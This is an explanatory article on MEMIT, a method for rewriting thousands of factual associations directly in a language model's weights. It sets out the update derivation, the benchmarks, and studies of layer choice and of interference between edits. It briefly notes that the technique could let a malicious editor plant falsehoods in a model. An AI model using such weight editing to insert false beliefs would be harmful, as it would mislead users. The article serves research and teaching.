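# MEMIT: editing thousands of facts in a language model at once

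## What MEMIT is for and what a good edit must do

MEMIT is a method for changing thousands of facts in a language model at once. It computes new values for some of the model's weights, the numbers set during training, without retraining the model. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) and tested it with up to 10,000 facts on two open models, GPT-J with 6 billion weights and GPT-NeoX with 20 billion.

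A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. These probabilities can reflect facts, as when OpenAI's GPT-3 predicts "basketball" after "Michael Jordan plays the sport". GPT-3 also makes mistakes, and Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues give examples of two common kinds on the MEMIT project page. One is a gap in specialised knowledge, such as placing the star Arneb in the constellation Aquila instead of Lepus. The other is outdated information, such as naming Mike Pence as the current vice president, which was true when much of GPT-3's training text was written but false by 2022.

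Retraining could fix both errors, but it would cost far more than a few thousand sentences justify, so researchers are interested in writing the corrections directly into the weights. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues did this with the results of the November 2022 US elections and with the constellations of 289 stars. The star edits raised GPT-J's accuracy on those stars from 53% to 86%. They warn that the same technique would let a malicious editor plant falsehoods.

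Instead of editing the weights, one can write a new fact into the prompt ahead of the question, or keep a store of facts and fetch the few that match each question. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) tested both against MEMIT. The prompt can hold only so many facts, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, and the store must be searched at every query. Editing the weights adds no work when the model is used, but it can damage things that nobody meant to change.

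MEMIT edits facts that can be written as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Michael Jordan, plays sport, basketball). To find out which object a model associates with a subject and relation, one writes the pair as a prompt, such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and looks at the model's prediction. An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object, here with "baseball". MEMIT takes a list of such requests, in which no two requests may give different objects for the same subject and relation. For example, the same list can't change Jordan's sport to both baseball and soccer.

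### How a layer could hold a fact

GPT-J, like most large language models, is a transformer: it holds one vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for a token after layer $l$ is its hidden state, $h^l$. Each layer adds two things to it:

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

The first addition, $a^l$, comes from attention, the part of the layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. The second, $m^l$, comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on one token at a time through two weight matrices:

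$$m^{l} = W_{out}\,\sigma\big(W_{in}\,\gamma(h^{l-1})\big)$$

Here $\gamma$ rescales the hidden state, $W_{in}$ expands it (usually to four times its length), $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry, and $W_{out}$ returns the result to the original length. Because each layer only adds to the hidden state, a change to one MLP's output stays in the running sum, and every later layer receives it as part of its input.

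Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that these MLPs work as memories in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They sampled 160 rows from the first matrices of the MLPs in a 16-layer model and retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each row most strongly. Graduate students who read the passages found at least one recognisable pattern for every row. One row in the lowest layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the top layer responded to text about television shows. In this interpretation, each row of the first matrix is a key that detects a pattern, and the matching row of the second matrix is its value. The MLP returns the sum of the values, each weighted by how strongly its key responds.

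MEMIT rests on a different version of the idea, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which also introduced MEMIT's direct predecessor, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). In this version, the second matrix alone is the memory, and its single rows have no separate role. The key $k$ is the whole vector that enters $W_{out}$, the value $v$ is the whole vector that comes out, and recall is one multiplication, $v = Wk$. Any matrix can serve as a store of this kind. Given a list of key-value pairs, we choose $W$ so that each $Wk_i$ is as close as possible to $v_i$. If there are no more pairs than entries in a key, and the keys are linearly independent, $W$ can return every value exactly. With more pairs, it generally can't, and the usual choice is the $W$ with the smallest total squared error.

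For a fact about Michael Jordan, the relevant key is the one at "Jordan", the last token of the subject. Causal tracing pointed to that position. This method corrupts the subject in a prompt, then restores single internal states to see which ones bring back the right answer. So the key represents the subject, and the value carries what the model should recall about him, including his sport. The ROME paper presents this as a hypothesis about how transformers store facts and uses successful editing as the test.

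### The editors of 2022

The obvious method was fine-tuning, which continues training on the new statement until the model produces it. Training moves the weights along the gradient, the direction that most quickly makes the new object more probable. With a single example, this overfits. The model learns the sentence but not its rewordings, or starts giving the new answer to questions about other subjects. Remedies try to keep the weights near their old values, either with a hard limit on how far each can move or with weight decay, a softer penalty. As its baseline, the MEMIT paper fine-tunes one layer of GPT-J with weight decay.

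MEND, introduced in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021), starts from the same gradient but trains small auxiliary networks to turn it into a better weight change. The gradient of a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix has 100 million entries, far too many to feed through a network. But the gradient from one token is always the product of two vectors, $\delta u^{\top}$, where $u$ is the input to the matrix and $\delta$ is the error signal at its output. MEND's networks take in these two vectors and return two new ones, whose product, scaled by a learned step size, is the edit.

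MEND's training rewards edits that carry over to a rewording and penalises any change in the model's output on an unrelated input. After an edit changes the answer to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" from Theresa May to Boris Johnson, the answer to "Who is the UK PM?" should change too, but the answer to a question about Messi's team should not. To make several edits at once, MEND computes each change separately and adds them up. In a test by Mitchell and colleagues on a small question-answering model, the success rate fell from 98% with one edit to 67% with 125.

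ROME needs no auxiliary network. It writes one fact into the second matrix of one MLP, in three steps:

1. Find the key $k_*$ by running the model on the subject's name after various random openings and averaging the vectors that enter $W_{out}$ at the last token.
2. Find the value $v_*$ by gradient descent on the MLP's output vector, with all weights frozen, until the model predicts the new object. A second term keeps the continuation of "Michael Jordan is a" close to what it was, so that the edit changes his sport without changing what sort of thing he is.
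3. Change the matrix so that it returns exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$ and disturbs its other outputs as little as possible.

The third step has a closed solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves $v_*$, as required. The matrix $C$ summarizes the directions that existing keys use, and it steers the change away from directions common in ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 keys collected by running the model on Wikipedia text.

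ROME can run again for a second fact, and a third, and so on to ten thousand. This is sequential editing, and it does not give the same result as batch editing, which solves for all the facts in one update. The formula shows why. Suppose a first edit has stored $v_1$ under $k_1$, and a second edit then adds its own term for $k_2$. The matrix now returns for the first key

$$v_1 + \Lambda_2\,(k_2^{\top}C^{-1}k_1)$$

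which equals $v_1$ only if the product in brackets is zero. For two basketball players, whose keys probably resemble each other, it is unlikely to be. $C$ offers no protection, because it describes keys from Wikipedia text and contains nothing about the edits made since. Each new fact goes in exactly and pushes the earlier ones slightly off target, so the first of 10,000 edits has to survive 9,999 pushes. A joint update puts all the keys into one equation and balances them against each other.

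MEMIT's advantage over ROME seems to come from solving for many facts together, rather than from accepting the smallest squared error where ROME requires an exact fit. In *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024) showed that both methods pursue the same goal, preserving old outputs while storing new ones. They also derived a version of ROME that fits a whole batch exactly, and it handled up to 10,000 edits about as well as MEMIT. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found on GPT-J and two newer models that MEMIT loses its advantage when it is applied one fact at a time. They proved that, for editors that ignore earlier edits, the worst-case size of the edited matrix grows in proportion to the number of edits, while for the joint solution it stays below a fixed limit.

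### Scoring an edit

Getting "baseball" after the one prompt used for the edit proves little. The MEMIT paper sets four requirements:

- *Efficacy*: the edit works on its own prompt.
- *Generalization*: it also works on rewordings, such as "What sport does he play professionally?"
- *Specificity*: similar subjects keep their facts, so Kobe Bryant still plays basketball.
- *Fluency*: the model still writes normal text, and not "baseball baseball baseball".

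To measure these, the ROME paper introduced CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts. False facts make a harder test than true ones because a model may already lean towards a true answer before it is edited. In a typical entry, the requested edit changes Percy Snow from a linebacker in American football to a goaltender. The editing prompt is "Percy Snow, the". Two further prompts test generalization by putting an irrelevant sentence first, in one case a remark about the Indomalayan realm. Ten neighbourhood prompts test specificity by asking about other linebackers, such as Clay Matthews Jr. and Nathan Stupar. These neighbours were chosen because their keys should lie close to Snow's, so a careless edit is most likely to affect them.

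All three scores compare two probabilities. Efficacy is the percentage of edits after which the new object is more probable than the true one on the editing prompt, $P(\text{goaltender}) > P(\text{linebacker})$. Generalization applies the same test to the rewordings. Specificity reverses the test, so for Clay Matthews Jr., "linebacker" must still be more probable than "goaltender".

Two more scores use text the model generates from prompts such as "Percy Snow is incredible at". Fluency is a weighted sum of the entropies of two-word and three-word sequences in that text, and it drops when the text is repetitive. Consistency measures how closely the text's vocabulary matches that of Wikipedia articles about subjects for which the new object is true, in this case real goaltenders.

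The second test set, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), consists of true question-and-answer pairs. One record contains a question about the year the Panzer 58 entered service, the answer (1958), a rewording of the question, and an unrelated question about the end of the Wave Hill walk-off. Here the right answer must be the model's top prediction. When an answer has several tokens, the usual practice, according to Pohl and colleagues, is to check each token in turn and give credit for the fraction that are the model's top prediction.

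That is a much stricter standard than CounterFact's. Suppose that after the edit the model gives "goaltender" 3%, "linebacker" 2% and "quarterback" 10%. CounterFact records a success because "goaltender" is more probable than "linebacker", even though the model would answer "quarterback". The choice of rule can change how editors rank. When Pohl and colleagues scored four of them on CounterFact facts in GPT-J, MEMIT came first by the comparison of two probabilities and last by top prediction. Even the stricter rule can overstate an editor's success. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out that evaluations commonly feed the correct answer's tokens to the model as it generates and cut the output to the answer's length, so early mistakes and rambling continuations go unpenalized.

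zsRE is the weaker test of specificity, though. Its unrelated question can come from anywhere in the data, and an edit to a fact about the Panzer 58 is unlikely to affect one about an Australian strike. The specificity score is the model's accuracy on these unrelated questions, and GPT-J gets only 27% of them right before any edit. A score of 27 after editing therefore means that accuracy is roughly unchanged.

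Both test sets combine efficacy ($E$), generalization ($G$) and specificity ($S$) into one overall score, their harmonic mean:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{E} + \frac{1}{G} + \frac{1}{S}}$$

Small numbers have large reciprocals, so one bad result dominates the sum. The ROME paper reports that GPT-J, after fine-tuning on single CounterFact edits, scores 100 for efficacy, 96.6 for generalization and 10.3 for specificity. The ordinary average is 69, even though the model now gets nine in ten neighbouring facts wrong. The harmonic mean is 25.5. Unedited GPT-J has a specificity of 83.5 on CounterFact but an overall score of only 22.4, because it rarely prefers the false object. The formula leaves out fluency and consistency, so a model can get a decent overall score while producing unreadable text.

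All of these scores measure edits to simple facts. Meng and colleagues state that MEMIT does not cover spatial or temporal reasoning, mathematics, linguistic knowledge or procedural knowledge. Each edit also works in only one direction. "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" are separate edits because the first has Tim Cook as its subject and the second has Apple. They have different keys in the model's memory, so rewriting the value under one key doesn't change the value under the other. Changing Apple's CEO in both directions therefore requires including both triples in the list of edits.

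## Computing new weights for a batch of facts

MEMIT turns a list of requests into new weights in two stages. First, without changing any weights, it uses gradient descent to find a vector for each fact that would make the model give the new object. Then it solves a matrix equation for the weights that come closest to producing all those vectors. MEMIT repeats the second stage at several layers, but to keep the explanation simple, suppose we change only the matrix $W_{out}$ in one layer. In GPT-J, this matrix turns keys with 16,384 entries into values with 4,096 entries.

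### Keys and target vectors

The first step is to remove contradictory requests, such as one to change Michael Jordan's sport to baseball and another to change it to soccer. Meng and colleagues did this with CounterFact before their tests. The equations still have a solution if the contradictory requests are left in, but it gives neither sport.

Each remaining fact needs a key. Attention mixes whatever text precedes the subject into this vector, so MEMIT, like ROME, averages it over several random openings $x_j$ before the subject $s_i$:

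$$k_i = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} k(x_j + s_i)$$

For ROME, Meng and colleagues used 50 model-generated openings of two to ten tokens. The relation does not appear in the formula. GPT-J processes text from left to right, so its state at "Jordan" can't depend on whether the next words are "plays the sport of" or "was born in". Both facts therefore get the same key, which causes problems later.

The target vector does depend on the relation and the object. Take the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and let $h_i$ be the hidden state at "Jordan" after the chosen layer. We add a vector $\delta_i$ to $h_i$, let the rest of the model run as usual, and see how probable "baseball" has become. Gradient descent adjusts $\delta_i$ and nothing else:

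$$z_i = h_i + \arg\min_{\delta_i}\ \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} -\log \mathbb{P}_{h_i+\delta_i}\big[o_i \mid x_j \oplus p_i\big]$$

Here $p_i$ is the prompt, $x_j \oplus p_i$ is the prompt with a random opening in front, and $o_i$ is the new object. The negative logarithm is zero when the model is certain of the object and grows as the probability falls. The result, $z_i$, is the target vector. On GPT-J the descent runs for 25 steps, and MEMIT caps the length of $\delta_i$ at three quarters of the length of $h_i$. On GPT-NeoX it runs for 20 steps with a cap of three tenths. The cap is presumably there because gradient descent can always gain a little more probability with a longer vector, and a longer vector disturbs more when it is written into the weights. According to *MetaKE* (Liu, Gao and Wu, 2026), editors of this family also add a penalty like ROME's, which keeps the edit from shifting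 the model's other predictions about the subject.

ROME optimizes the MLP's output, while MEMIT optimizes the hidden state. At a single layer this makes little difference, because moving the output by $\delta_i$ moves the hidden state by $\delta_i$ as well. The value that the matrix should return for $k_i$ is therefore its present output plus the change, $m_i = W_0k_i + \delta_i$. (When MEMIT edits several layers, each one gets a share of $\delta_i$.)

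Gradient descent with a fixed number of steps can run longer than it needs to. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) compared facts that MEMIT had written into Llama-3-8B with facts that the model had learned in training. The model gave the learned facts an average probability of 0.49 and the edited ones 0.77. They propose stopping as soon as the new object is the model's top prediction after every opening. This lowered the average for edited facts to 0.41 and cut the time per edit from 8.7 seconds to 3.3. After 10,000 edits in successive batches of 100, early stopping also raised the overall score from 50 to 57, though both scores are poor.

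### Solving for the weights

We now have a key and a wanted value for each of $u$ facts. Write the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K_1$ and the values as the columns of $M_1$. The matrix $W_{out}$ should return these values, but it is already in use for everything else the model does. Suppose it holds $n$ older pairs, with keys $K_0$ and values $M_0$, and that training has left it at the best least-squares fit to them. The new matrix should fit old and new pairs together:

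$$W_1 = \arg\min_{\hat{W}}\ \Big(\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\hat{W}k_i - m_i\|^2}_{\text{old pairs}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+u}\|\hat{W}k_i - m_i\|^2}_{\text{new facts}}\Big)$$

A sum of squares is smallest where its derivative is zero. For the original matrix $W_0$, which had only the old pairs to fit, this condition reads

$$W_0K_0K_0^{\top} = M_0K_0^{\top}$$

For the new matrix, written as $W_0 + \Delta$, it reads

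$$(W_0+\Delta)(K_0K_0^{\top} + K_1K_1^{\top}) = M_0K_0^{\top} + M_1K_1^{\top}$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes $M_0$ altogether:

$$\Delta\,(K_0K_0^{\top} + K_1K_1^{\top}) = (M_1 - W_0K_1)\,K_1^{\top}$$

With the abbreviations $R = M_1 - W_0K_1$ and $C_0 = K_0K_0^{\top}$, this gives MEMIT's update:

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

The residual $R$ has one column per fact, which is the difference between the value we want and the value the old matrix returns. At a single layer, this column is just $\delta_i$. Multiplying by $K_1^{\top}$ pairs each difference with its key. Like ROME's $C^{-1}$, the inverse shrinks the change in directions that keys use heavily, but it is computed from the new keys as well as the old ones.

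Nobody can list the facts that GPT-J picked up in training, and the formula doesn't require it. The old values have dropped out, and the old keys survive only in $C_0$, which is the sum of $kk^{\top}$ over all of them. That sum is a square table of 16,384 by 16,384 numbers whether it covers a thousand keys or a billion, and like any sum it can be estimated from a sample. Like ROME, MEMIT uses keys from Wikipedia text. It averages $kk^{\top}$ over them and scales the average by a constant:

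$$C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[kk^{\top}\big]$$

The derivation assumes that training left the matrix at a least-squares optimum, which seems doubtful for one matrix among many trained together. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, by Gupta and colleagues, derives the same formula without this assumption, starting from the goal of preserving the matrix's old outputs, whatever they are.

### How far an edit gets

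A matrix with one row and two columns is enough to show how the update behaves. Let

$$W_0 = \begin{bmatrix}1 & 0\end{bmatrix}, \qquad C_0 = \begin{bmatrix}9 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{bmatrix}$$

so that old keys use the first direction much more than the second. We want to raise the output for one key by 2, so $R = 2$.

If the key is $(1,0)$, the matrix in brackets is $\mathrm{diag}(10, 1)$ and the update is $\Delta = [0.2,\ 0]$. This raises the output from 1 to 1.2, when we wanted 3. If the key is $(0,1)$, the matrix in brackets is $\mathrm{diag}(9, 2)$ and the update is $\Delta = [0,\ 1]$. This raises the output from 0 to 1, when we wanted 2. ROME's formula gives the full increase of 2 for either key. The table compares the errors, with the squared error on old keys calculated as $\Delta C_0\Delta^{\top}$.

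| Key | Update | Output moves by | Error on old keys | Error on new fact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | none | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| (1, 0) | MEMIT | 0.2 | 0.36 | 3.24 | 3.6 |
| (1, 0) | ROME | 2 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| (0, 1) | none | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | MEMIT | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | ROME | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

For the key $(1,0)$, the exact edit does a hundred times as much damage to old outputs as MEMIT's edit, so the least-squares solution hardly changes the weights.

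For a single fact, the share of the wanted change that MEMIT writes has a simple form, which Liu and colleagues derive:

$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}, \qquad \rho = k^{\top}C_0^{-1}k$$

In the example, $\rho$ is 1/9 for the first key and 1 for the second, which gives shares of 0.1 and 0.5. Real facts also vary widely. Among 500 sampled requests, the value of $\rho$ at the 95th percentile was about 49 times the value at the 5th on zsRE, and four to five times on CounterFact. When gradient descent looks for the target vector, it finds a $\delta_i$ that works if the matrix delivers all of it, but the matrix delivers only a fraction, which varies from fact to fact. MetaKE tests each candidate target on a provisional edited matrix, so that gradient descent can correct for the part that the matrix won't deliver.

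The same shortfall probably explains a difference in the early-stopping experiments on Llama-3-8B. Before Gupta and colleagues added early stopping, the facts that MEMIT wrote had an average probability of 0.77, compared with 0.99 for the batch version of ROME, which fits every target exactly. With early stopping, the averages drop to 0.41 and 0.61. So a target that overshoots partly makes up for an update that falls short.

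The constant $\lambda$ controls how much weight the old associations get relative to the new ones. The sum of $kk^{\top}$ over $n$ keys is $n$ times their average, so $\lambda$ is in effect the number of old keys we assume the matrix holds. It is 15,000 on GPT-J, compared with up to 10,000 new keys, and 20,000 on GPT-NeoX. If we make $C_0$ four times larger in the example, the output for $(0,1)$ moves by 0.4 instead of 1. Meng and colleagues varied $\lambda$ on GPT-J and found that, as the formula predicts, raising it steadily improves specificity and fluency but lowers efficacy and generalization. The overall score peaked at a $\lambda$ of around 10,000. ROME needs no such constant, because $C$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of its update, so any scaling cancels.

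### Several facts about one subject

Now suppose that the list contains two facts about the same person. They have different relations, so they don't contradict each other and both pass the first check. But they share a key. In the example, let both have the key $(0,1)$, and let the wanted outputs be 4 and 0. Then

$$K_1 = \begin{bmatrix}0 & 0\\ 1 & 1\end{bmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{bmatrix}4 & 0\end{bmatrix}, \qquad \Delta = \begin{bmatrix}0 & 4\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}9 & 0\\ 0 & 3\end{bmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{bmatrix}0 & \tfrac{4}{3}\end{bmatrix}$$

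The output is 4/3 for both facts, although their targets are 4 and 0. Without any old keys to protect, it would be 2, the average of the targets. No matrix can fit both facts exactly, because they have the same input but different outputs. The batch version of ROME fails here because it has to invert $K_1^{\top}C_0^{-1}K_1$, which is a two-by-two matrix of ones and has no inverse. Gupta and colleagues suggest removing facts whose keys are not independent. In practice, they add 0.1 to each diagonal entry of this matrix to keep the calculation stable, so the fit is no longer exact.

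Real models behave much like the example. Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, built a set of 100 facts about one John Smith, each with a different relation, and a second set with the same relations and objects but 100 different names. With different names, MEMIT's success rate hardly changed with batch size. With John Smith alone, it dropped sharply at two facts and was below 0.5 at ten. At 100 facts, the success rate on Llama-3-8B was 0.38 for John Smith and 0.99 for the different names. On GPT-J, the rates were 0.27 and 1.00.

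They also checked that the shared key caused the failures. In "John Smith's father is", nothing comes before the subject, so all 100 keys are identical. In "The name of the father of John Smith is", the relation comes first and affects the key. On a small Qwen model, the average distance between keys was 0 with the first wording and 10.5 with the second, compared with about 26 for different subjects. More edits succeeded as the distance between keys increased.

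MEMIT-Merge keeps the shared key and changes the targets. It groups the requests by subject and runs one gradient descent per group, looking for a single vector that makes the model give the right object for every relation in the group:

$$v = \arg\min_{v}\sum_{j} -\log \mathbb{P}_v\big[o_j \mid (s, r_j)\big]$$

One value vector can hold several facts about a subject because it has thousands of entries, and later layers extract different information from it depending on the relation in the prompt. For example, the vector at "Smith" can encode both Smith's father and Smith's nationality. Standard MEMIT runs gradient descent on the vector separately for each fact, and the update then averages the results.

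After merging, success at 100 facts rose from 0.38 to 0.71 on Llama-3-8B and from 0.27 to 0.51 on GPT-J. Both results are well short of the over 90% reported in the abstract, which is for batches where standard MEMIT still succeeds about half the time. A hundred facts may be too many for one vector of limited length. On Llama-3-8B, plain fine-tuning had almost the same success rate for John Smith, 0.67, but its specificity was 0.27, compared with 0.98 for the merged edits.

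None of this shows up in MEMIT's original results, because CounterFact has only 1.1 records per subject on average. Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) point this out in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* and supply a test set with 4.9 records per subject. They used MEMIT to edit pairs of facts into GPT-J. When both facts had the same subject, the cosine similarity of the two keys was close to 1 (the value for vectors that point the same way), and the model was much less likely to retain the first fact. This happened in both joint and successive updates. If someone updates a person's employer, title and city of residence at once, some of the edits are therefore likely to fail, even though each would succeed alone.

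Keys that are merely similar can interfere too, and a larger batch has more of them. In *NAMET*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025) counted an edit as successful only if the model produced the new object. On Llama-2-7B, MEMIT's success rate fell from 98.5% with 200 CounterFact facts to 86.8% with 1,000. The half of the facts whose keys were most similar to others in the batch accounted for 73% of the failures, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This is moderate evidence for interference, but there could be other causes. The model determines the keys, so Dai and colleagues spread out the targets instead, by placing meaningless filler tokens before the prompts during gradient descent. This required changing one line of MEMIT's code, and more than 90% of edits then succeeded on each of six models at 10,000 facts.

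### What the computation costs

Computing the target vectors takes most of the time. For 10,000 facts on GPT-J, Meng and colleagues needed 6.54 hours to find them, or about 2.4 seconds each, and 0.90 hours for the update itself. They computed the targets one at a time, but the targets don't depend on each other, so several GPUs could share the work. The slowest part of the update is inverting $C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top}$. This matrix has 16,384 rows and columns regardless of the number of facts, so editing fewer facts saves little time on this step.

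These figures leave out the statistics on keys, which one has to collect once for each new model. The 100,000 Wikipedia samples contain about 44 million tokens, each with its own key, according to *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025). Running GPT-J over them for all the edited layers takes 36 hours on one GPU, several times as long as making the 10,000 edits.

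The Wikipedia sample must contain enough tokens for $C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top}$ to have an inverse. This matrix is a sum of terms $kk^{\top}$, each of which covers a single direction. Because the matrix has 16,384 rows, it is invertible only if the terms together cover all 16,384 directions, which requires 16,384 linearly independent keys. A single edit supplies only one, so the Wikipedia sample has to supply the other 16,383.

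This minimum was too small. When MEMIT edited 1,024 facts in GPT-J, its overall score was 65.0 with the minimum sample and 88.7 with the full 44 million tokens. The likely reason is that an inverse can exist and still be very inaccurate. If a small sample barely covers some directions that ordinary text uses, changes in those directions appear harmless, and the update makes large ones. Doubling the minimum to about 33,000 tokens raised the score to 88.2.

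Llama-2-7B was harder because many of its keys were very similar. When the batch was small, even twice the minimum sample sometimes left the matrix without an inverse, so Gupta and colleagues had to add a small regularization term. They recommend ten times the minimum as a general rule, which is still less than 0.4% of the original sample and takes minutes instead of days. They tested this on single edits and single batches, and did not measure whether the smaller sample protects the model's other abilities equally well.

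## Choosing the layers and dividing the change among them

MEMIT divides the change among several layers, rather than making it all in one matrix as described so far. It edits layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J and layers 6 to 10 in GPT-NeoX. Each edited layer can supply part of the change because every MLP adds its output to the same hidden state.

### Causal tracing on GPT-J

Meng and colleagues chose the layers by causal tracing, which runs the same prompt through the model three times:

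1. The first run is normal and records every hidden state.
2. The second run adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, which makes the right answer much less probable.
3. The third run adds the same noise but resets one hidden state to its value from the first run.

If the right answer becomes more probable again in the third run, the restored state must carry information that leads to it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "The Space Needle is in the city of", where noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

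For GPT-J, Meng and colleagues used 501 true statements that the model completed correctly, with ten samples of noise for each. They restored the hidden states one at a time and averaged the gain in probability over the statements. They did the same for MLP and attention outputs, but restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. MLP outputs mattered most at the last token of the subject, and attention outputs at the last token of the prompt.

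If restoring the state after layer 4 at "Needle" brings back "Seattle", that state may already contain the city, or it may contain only the tower's name, which later MLPs use to look up the city. To tell these apart, Meng and colleagues repeated the test while holding the MLPs at that token to their outputs from the noisy run, so that the MLPs could not respond to the restored state. This made restoration much less effective in the early layers, and the difference shrank after layer 8. Holding attention fixed in the same way changed little. They took layers 3 to 8, where the difference was largest, to be the ones where MLPs look up the fact.

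They then tested the choice by editing five sets of layers. Four sets came from the region identified by tracing, and among these, editing more layers improved efficacy, generalization and specificity. The fifth set, made up of late layers, did considerably worse, as did edits to attention instead of MLPs. These results favour early and middle MLPs over late ones, but with only one set from outside the region, they can't show that the layers chosen by tracing are the best ones.

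### Dividing the change

The target vector $z_i$ is a hidden state after the last edited layer, $L$, which is layer 8 in GPT-J. MEMIT starts at the lowest edited layer and works upward. The change it tries to write at layer $l$ is

$$r_i^l = \frac{z_i - h_i^L}{L - l + 1}$$

Each layer's share is the gap that still remains at layer 8 divided by the number of layers left to edit, including the current one. Layer 3 therefore gets a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and layer 8 everything that is left. At each layer, MEMIT collects the keys, computes the update with the single-layer formula and changes the matrix. Because this change alters the inputs of every layer above, MEMIT then runs the model again to get the next layer's keys and the remaining gap to the same target.

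Meng and colleagues spread the change evenly across the layers because earlier research had found that edits are more robust when the weights move less. When a change is split into six equal parts, the squared sizes of the parts add up to one sixth of the squared size of the full change.

Suppose the gap is 6. If every layer adds its full share, each adds 1 and the gap closes. But the least-squares update usually produces only part of the intended change. The table shows what happens if each layer adds 80% of its share and nothing else in the model changes.

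| Layer | Gap before | Share | Written | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 5.20 |
| 4 | 5.20 | 1.04 | 0.83 | 4.37 |
| 5 | 4.37 | 1.09 | 0.87 | 3.49 |
| 6 | 3.49 | 1.16 | 0.93 | 2.56 |
| 7 | 2.56 | 1.28 | 1.03 | 1.54 |
| 8 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 0.31 |

About 0.31 remains, or 5% of the original gap. A single layer delivering 80% of the change would leave 1.2, as would six layers each given a fixed share of 1. MEMIT leaves less because it measures the gap again after each layer and passes any shortfall on to the layers above.

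Dividing the change among layers helps less for keys that are harder to write. If each layer delivers half of its share, 23% of the gap remains, compared with 50% for a single layer. If each delivers a tenth, 78% remains, compared with 90% for a single layer.

In a real model, whatever layer 3 writes passes through the attention and MLPs of layers 4 to 8, which may strengthen or weaken it. Still, measurements in *DOW-KE* (2026) fit the example. The part of the change that is not achieved shrinks steadily as more layers are edited, but some of it remains even when all the layers are used.

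### Does tracing find the best layers?

Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work better at the layers where a model appears to store the fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME to edit each one at nine layers, one layer at a time. For each edit, they measured how far the new object's probability rose as a fraction of the largest possible rise. They then compared these results with the size of the effect that tracing had found at each layer for that fact.

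A fact's tracing result was not a useful predictor of edit success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6 (counting from one), the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between tracing result and success was slightly negative, at -0.13.

The 94.7% figure probably reflects mostly the difference between the last layer and the rest, since ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But tracing added little even where layer choice explained less. For success on rewordings, layer choice explained 27.9% of the variance and tracing added 2.4 percentage points.

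Hase and colleagues repeated the test with MEMIT on five layers and with fine-tuning on one layer and on five. They also varied the task, for example by erasing or reinforcing a fact instead of replacing it. Across all combinations, tracing added at most 3.2 points to the explained variance in success on the editing prompt. The maximum came from fine-tuning five layers on a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the model had to give the true answer despite noise on the subject. For MEMIT, tracing added 0.1 points on ordinary edits and at most 0.9 on any task.

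MEMIT, however, does not trace the facts it edits. It chooses one set of layers for every edit by averaging tracing results over 501 other facts. The experiment shows that tracing each fact separately would not improve on this. Whether the average picks good layers is a separate question, but the experiment weakens the reason for trusting it, because many of the 652 facts had their largest tracing effects at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside MEMIT's range (4 to 9 in this numbering), and editing inside the range still worked.

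Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Information builds up in the hidden state from layer to layer, so a strong enough addition at one layer can override what the others contribute. They admit that this would be surprising. Swapping a transformer's layers around badly damages it, so it should matter where information enters.

Later studies have found mixed evidence that average tracing results predict where edits will succeed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares these results with the success of edits to every window of four layers, in two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. The rank correlation between tracing and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing suggested.

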